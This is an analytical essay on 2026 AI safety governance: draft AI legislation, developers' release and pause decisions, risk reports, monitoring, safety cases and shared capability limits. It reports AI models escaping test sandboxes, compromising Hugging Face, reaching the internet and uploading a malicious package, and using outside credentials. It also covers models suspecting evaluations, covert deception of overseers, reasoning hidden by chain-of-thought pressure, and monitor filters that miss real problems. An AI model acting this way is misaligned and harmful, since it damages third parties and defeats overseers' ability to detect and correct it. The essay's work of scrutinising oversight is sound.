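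In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an order could last 45 days.

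The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion follow California's SB 53, but there they determine what a company must write about, whereas in the draft they limit when the government can act. The word "imminent" matters more than either number. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost $1 billion and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The break-even probability of an attack is 1 per cent, so a judge who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would be applying a threshold fifty times too high. Requiring imminence also works badly for some dangers because, if attackers would need two years to build a weapon with a model's help, a halt would do most good at the start, when the attack was furthest away.

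Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. In terms of the break-even rule, the judge would have to weigh the harm from a false alarm but not from a missed hazard. The requirement of 50 casualties partly makes up for this because the court would have to find that the danger is serious, but it does not distinguish a risk to 51 people from a risk to 51 million.

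A demanding test has some merit because officials can abuse a power to block products. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a capricious executive branch had already targeted. Review by an independent judge is a sensible protection against such abuse, and it would work just as well if the judge also had to consider the harm from doing nothing. Because a 45-day order is temporary, a court could reasonably grant one on less evidence than it would want for a permanent ban.

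Critics also objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but a company could choose the evaluator least likely to find one.

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that third parties judge whether it is adequate. Its draft bill would instead have let a model stay in use unless the government showed it was dangerous. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, responded to criticism of the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put published proposals into legal language for a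 few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He also called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz answered that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would settle for.

By 4 December, Congress had three stronger proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

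| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A court finds a foreseeable, imminent risk above the casualty or damage limit | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government considers the model dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |
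| MONITOR Act | Always, until the regulator approves release | Independent verifiers |

When the evidence is inconclusive, the MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market, whereas Anthropic's draft would let it stay on. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards before a developer used them internally or released them. It would also add emergency powers, which its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs says are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That phrase, much like "imminent", fits slow-moving dangers poorly, but it would govern only emergencies.

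The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal testing body limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Slower gains would reduce the safety margin that developers need between tests. The bill's main weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that the emergency powers would begin almost at once, while most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would have to make that decision without most of the standards and tests the bill is meant to provide.

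## What AI developers decided on uncertain evidence

Under the written policies, a company's own leaders judge whether a model is safe enough. Several times in 2025 and 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had to do this before anyone could tell whether the model had a dangerous ability.

### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards it might not have needed

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the time that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet established that a model was sufficiently far below that level of capability.

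Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But making a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, and nobody knew whether the improvement would get a novice through all of them. Anthropic noted that models take longer to classify as they approach a threshold, and it had not finished classifying Opus 4.

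Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger protections anyway. Separate AI models, called classifiers, read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, the limit gave staff more time to notice a theft.

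The protections required what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computation, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company could remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. It had started preparing the protections after releasing Sonnet 3.7, partly to find their faults before it had to rely on them, so the work would have been useful even if Opus 4 had turned out harmless.

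When a company estimates how much risk safeguards like these remove, it has to allow for the chance that they are off for some traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The chats carried a label meant for internal use, which switched the filters off for about 50,000 people.

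### OpenAI's Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI became concerned about an unreleased model that it had not used in that test.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the announcement on a few days of tests and expert opinion, and was still testing the model.

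OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

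Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety for the first time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI wrote of great cost and delays to its research, but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

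By 1 September, the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In experts' tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

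The uncertainty was then about the model's safeguards rather than its abilities. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. But real attempts resemble one another, so they aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past filters and monitoring. We therefore can't tell from the refusal rate alone how well the whole system would resist attack.

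OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement. But by the rule of three, seeing no attempts in 100 such tests would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent, and the result would be weaker evidence if Astra had detected that it was being tested.

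OpenAI released Astra within days. It warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. By 11 September, demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

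OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had strengthened its network isolation in August but had evidently left a gap. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company now applies during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection.

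日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity and gave staff another 30 minutes to investigate. The automatic stop removes that delay for internet access, but less obvious misbehaviour could still continue for much longer than 35 seconds, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order.

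### When "cannot rule out" is enough

Both companies acted because they could not rule something out, but "cannot rule out" can describe a very wide range of probabilities. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 1,000 if it has a dangerous ability. Safeguards would remove 90 per cent of that loss but add a fixed loss of 5. Withholding the model would remove all of it but add a fixed loss of 50. The table gives the total expected loss for three probabilities that the model has the ability.

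| Choice | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 25 | 65 |
| Withhold | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Safeguards are worth adding when the probability is above about 0.6 per cent, while withholding the model is the best choice only above 45 per cent. If testers write "cannot rule out" whenever they put the probability above 5 per cent, that finding justifies safeguards without anyone having to agree on a more exact figure, but it doesn't settle whether to withhold the model. The phrase was therefore a good trigger for the Opus 4 protections, which imposed little burden and which Anthropic could later remove.

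Whether to withhold a model also depends heavily on how well its safeguards work. If they removed only half of the loss, withholding would be the best choice whenever the probability that the model has the ability was above 9 per cent. Once testers are sure that it has the ability, as OpenAI was by September, release is the better choice in this example only if the safeguards remove more than 95.5 per cent of the loss. A company in that position learns more from attacking its safeguards than from testing the model's abilities again.

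A finding of "cannot rule out" can still justify a stop if the stop is short and people use it to learn. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first announcement about Astra to a firm conclusion, and the early warning proved correct. Its monitoring rule works the same way on a smaller scale. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Pausing one job for an afternoon does little harm, so the company can reasonably put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

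An open-ended stop is harder to base on this trigger, because developers are running out of tests that could show it is safe to resume. Astra's perfect score on the public hacking test left no room to measure further progress. Anthropic had a similar problem with Model 2, which it uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If developers had to stop whenever they could not rule out danger, and no available test could rule it out, the stop would be permanent.

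Companies facing that prospect have a reason to change the rule or to interpret their results generously. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects them to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He thinks they have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he would like them to honour thresholds even when that seems pointless, because otherwise nobody can rely on a commitment made in advance.

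### How Anthropic arrives at a rating of "low"

Anthropic also rates the danger from models it is already using. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what their developers intend, was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August.

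The August report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after the company has done what it can to prevent it. It considers eight routes, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding flaws in code to help future models, and copying itself out of the company's control. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic then divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into three kinds and multiplies three terms for each:

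$$R=\sum_i P_i\,H_i\,U_i$$

Here *P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that remains after mitigation. Anthropic rates most of these terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
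| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with probability) | Low |

The formula is true by definition, and it shows what each reassuring claim depends on. For example, Anthropic has often seen models misbehave, so the claim in the first row holds only if the misbehaviour is minor or the company catches it.

The terms are not independent, though, because most of them rest on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let a model deceive the people overseeing it without leaving evidence. The absence of evidence of serious misalignment is reassuring if this claim is true, but if it is false, misalignment is more likely than it seemed and Anthropic is also less likely to catch it.

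Suppose that, if the claim is true, unknown misalignment across many situations has a 1 per cent probability and 30 per cent of its harm would get through. The expected harm is then 0.3 per cent of the possible harm. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance the claim is false, in which case the two figures are 20 and 90 per cent. The expected harm then roughly quadruples to 1.2 per cent, and most of it comes from the case that Anthropic considers unlikely.

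Mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in the same report give some grounds for that doubt. The company relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished the reasoning in up to 5.1 per cent of training episodes for one recent model, Mythos Preview. It also found that it had been wrong when it earlier thought it had removed almost every such error.

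Monitoring also involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Anthropic's second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, which left its researchers roughly 50 records a week to read. According to Mowshowitz, the same filter discarded more than half of the genuine problems in two categories. That may be acceptable if models misbehave often and in varied ways, because researchers will still see some cases. It would be much more dangerous if the misbehaviour were rare and of a kind the filter tends to discard.

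Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a risk estimate of "very low", but it had chosen "low" because recent security incidents had made it less certain of them. Raising the estimate was right, because doubt about the argument behind a very small estimate raises the expected risk. Mowshowitz agreed with moving away from "very low" and leaned towards "medium".

The effect of the new rating is less clear. Anthropic has not strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low", and it did not broadly slow its development. It told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet a review of 141,006 of its past test runs had found three security incidents that it missed at the time. The office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully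 answered whether there were others.

### What an outside reviewer found

The February report also rated the danger from models automating research as very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

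METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, when a model might speed research up dangerously long before that. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considered Anthropic's planned revisions and still found the support inadequate.

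Even when a company's conclusion is true, a bad argument for it is a problem because the company may use the same argument for the next model. METR's second reason, the absence of public reports, also could not have helped anyone decide whether to release Opus 4.6, because it was reassuring only after people had used the model for three months. METR therefore asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning.

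The August report included one measure closer to what METR wanted. Anthropic gave its models real problems that its researchers had already solved and checked how often the models found the cause. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent, and the company thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Stating that figure in advance makes it harder to explain away a high score. The company rated this risk as low, with less confidence than before. Anthropic's trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August report.

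The August report put the chance that each well-resourced group would try to develop a new biological weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. With ten such groups, the combined probability is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range that Mowshowitz cites.

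That is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per year. The British limit for large nuclear accidents, 1 in 100,000 a year, lies inside that range, though it applies to a single site, while Anthropic's figures cover groups anywhere in the world. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. A reader who saw only the company's verdict of "low" would not guess that its range went as high as 1 in 500. Mowshowitz thinks even 1 in 500 is too low, partly because, judging by history, states try to build such weapons more often than Anthropic assumes.

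### When a model suspects a test

In November 2026, Anthropic again rated a risk as low, this time the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

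This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe model always behaves well in a test, while a dangerous one behaves well 10 per cent of the time if it thinks the situation is real and 95 per cent of the time if it suspects a test. Good behaviour then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5 per cent if it never suspects a test, but only to about 4.6 per cent if it suspects one in 96 per cent of cases. A model can say it might be in a test without behaving differently, so the true effect may be much smaller, but the test results alone can't show that.

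A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour worse. In one incident that Anthropic found, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although Anthropic says the environment offered clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers then edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real and ran the model again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still carried out the attack.

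Editing a scenario to look more real or more staged is a useful check because it changes what the model has reason to believe but leaves the task the same. If the model behaves equally well in both versions, its good behaviour is better evidence of safety. If its behaviour differs, the rating should depend mainly on the version that looks real.

### Low risk now and 10 per cent within a decade

People can rate current models as low-risk and still see a serious chance of catastrophe later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and helped review the company's 2025 pilot report, personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

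The two judgements are consistent. A risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and doubles annually adds up to about 10 per cent over ten years, and half of that comes in the final year. An accurate report on the first year's models would describe a small risk, and reports for several years afterwards would sound only slightly worse.

But they address different questions, and the low rating doesn't settle whether to keep developing more capable models. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment in the models it had by mid-July, including ways they might corrupt later ones. It also acknowledges that the company speeds up AI development elsewhere, because rivals copy its models and investors respond to its success. Anthropic concluded that the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks. If a developer believes that its industry's current course carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, its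 contribution to that later risk probably matters far more to the decision to continue than anything its present models might do.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigation. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

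*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, an idea borrowed from other industries. In OpenAI's version, the company needs the documentation in order to continue training, which is closer to the early start that Feakins and colleagues recommend than a report written just before release.

A developer writing a safety case for training has to make claims about a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI acknowledges that new and complex behaviour can appear at each level of capability, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. It can train smaller models first, as it did in August while holding back its largest run, and use their behaviour to argue that the larger model will be safe. That argument depends on the large model behaving like the small ones, much as the case for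 launching *Challenger* depended on the seals working the same way in the cold as they did when warm.

A rule that ties the pace of AI development to safety cases could fail if its standard of proof is too high or too low. No honest case for a much more capable model may meet a high standard, and companies would then come under pressure to abandon the rule. With a low standard, a skilled team could write a convincing case for almost any training run, so the rule would not slow development. OpenAI currently describes full safety cases as a goal, so a run can go ahead with less complete documentation. This is still better than none, because it records what the company assumed and makes a mistaken assumption easier to trace after an incident.

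Who applies the standard matters as much as the standard itself. A company that has reserved computers for a large run loses money every day it waits, and its own reviewers know this. Independent critics would help, as they do with other safety cases, but they would need to work quickly if the company has to decide again for every run.

### Limits that competitors would share

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as people's own capabilities grow. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. Monitoring is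 a sensible place to start because much of the reassurance in Anthropic's ratings depends on it, and because researchers can measure how well it works by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors catch.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives the word that actually comes next a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* steps, its perplexity is

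$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so developers could use it to notice an approaching limit earlier than they would with a test that models suddenly begin to pass.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks, such as breaking into computers, without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity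 alone would therefore let developers expand the kind of training that OpenAI had just paused for safety reasons.

The objection is weaker if developers rely mainly on other tests, as OpenAI's proposal allows. But as already described, models become too capable for those tests and may recognise when they are being tested. Developers would probably need new tests for each limit and would have to agree on them before anyone knew whose model would fail.

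The best argument for shared limits is that they reduce what a developer loses by waiting. OpenAI says that a company holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, and that its own pauses had this effect. In the earlier example, withholding a model meant a loss of 50 and was the best choice only if the chance of a dangerous ability was above 45 per cent. If 30 of that loss came from rivals getting ahead, an agreement that held them back too would reduce the loss to 20 and the threshold to 15 per cent. A finding of "cannot rule out" would then justify stopping in many more cases. The proposal does not yet specify where the first limit would lie or how a developer would pass it, so companies could endorse the proposal without committing to wait for anything.
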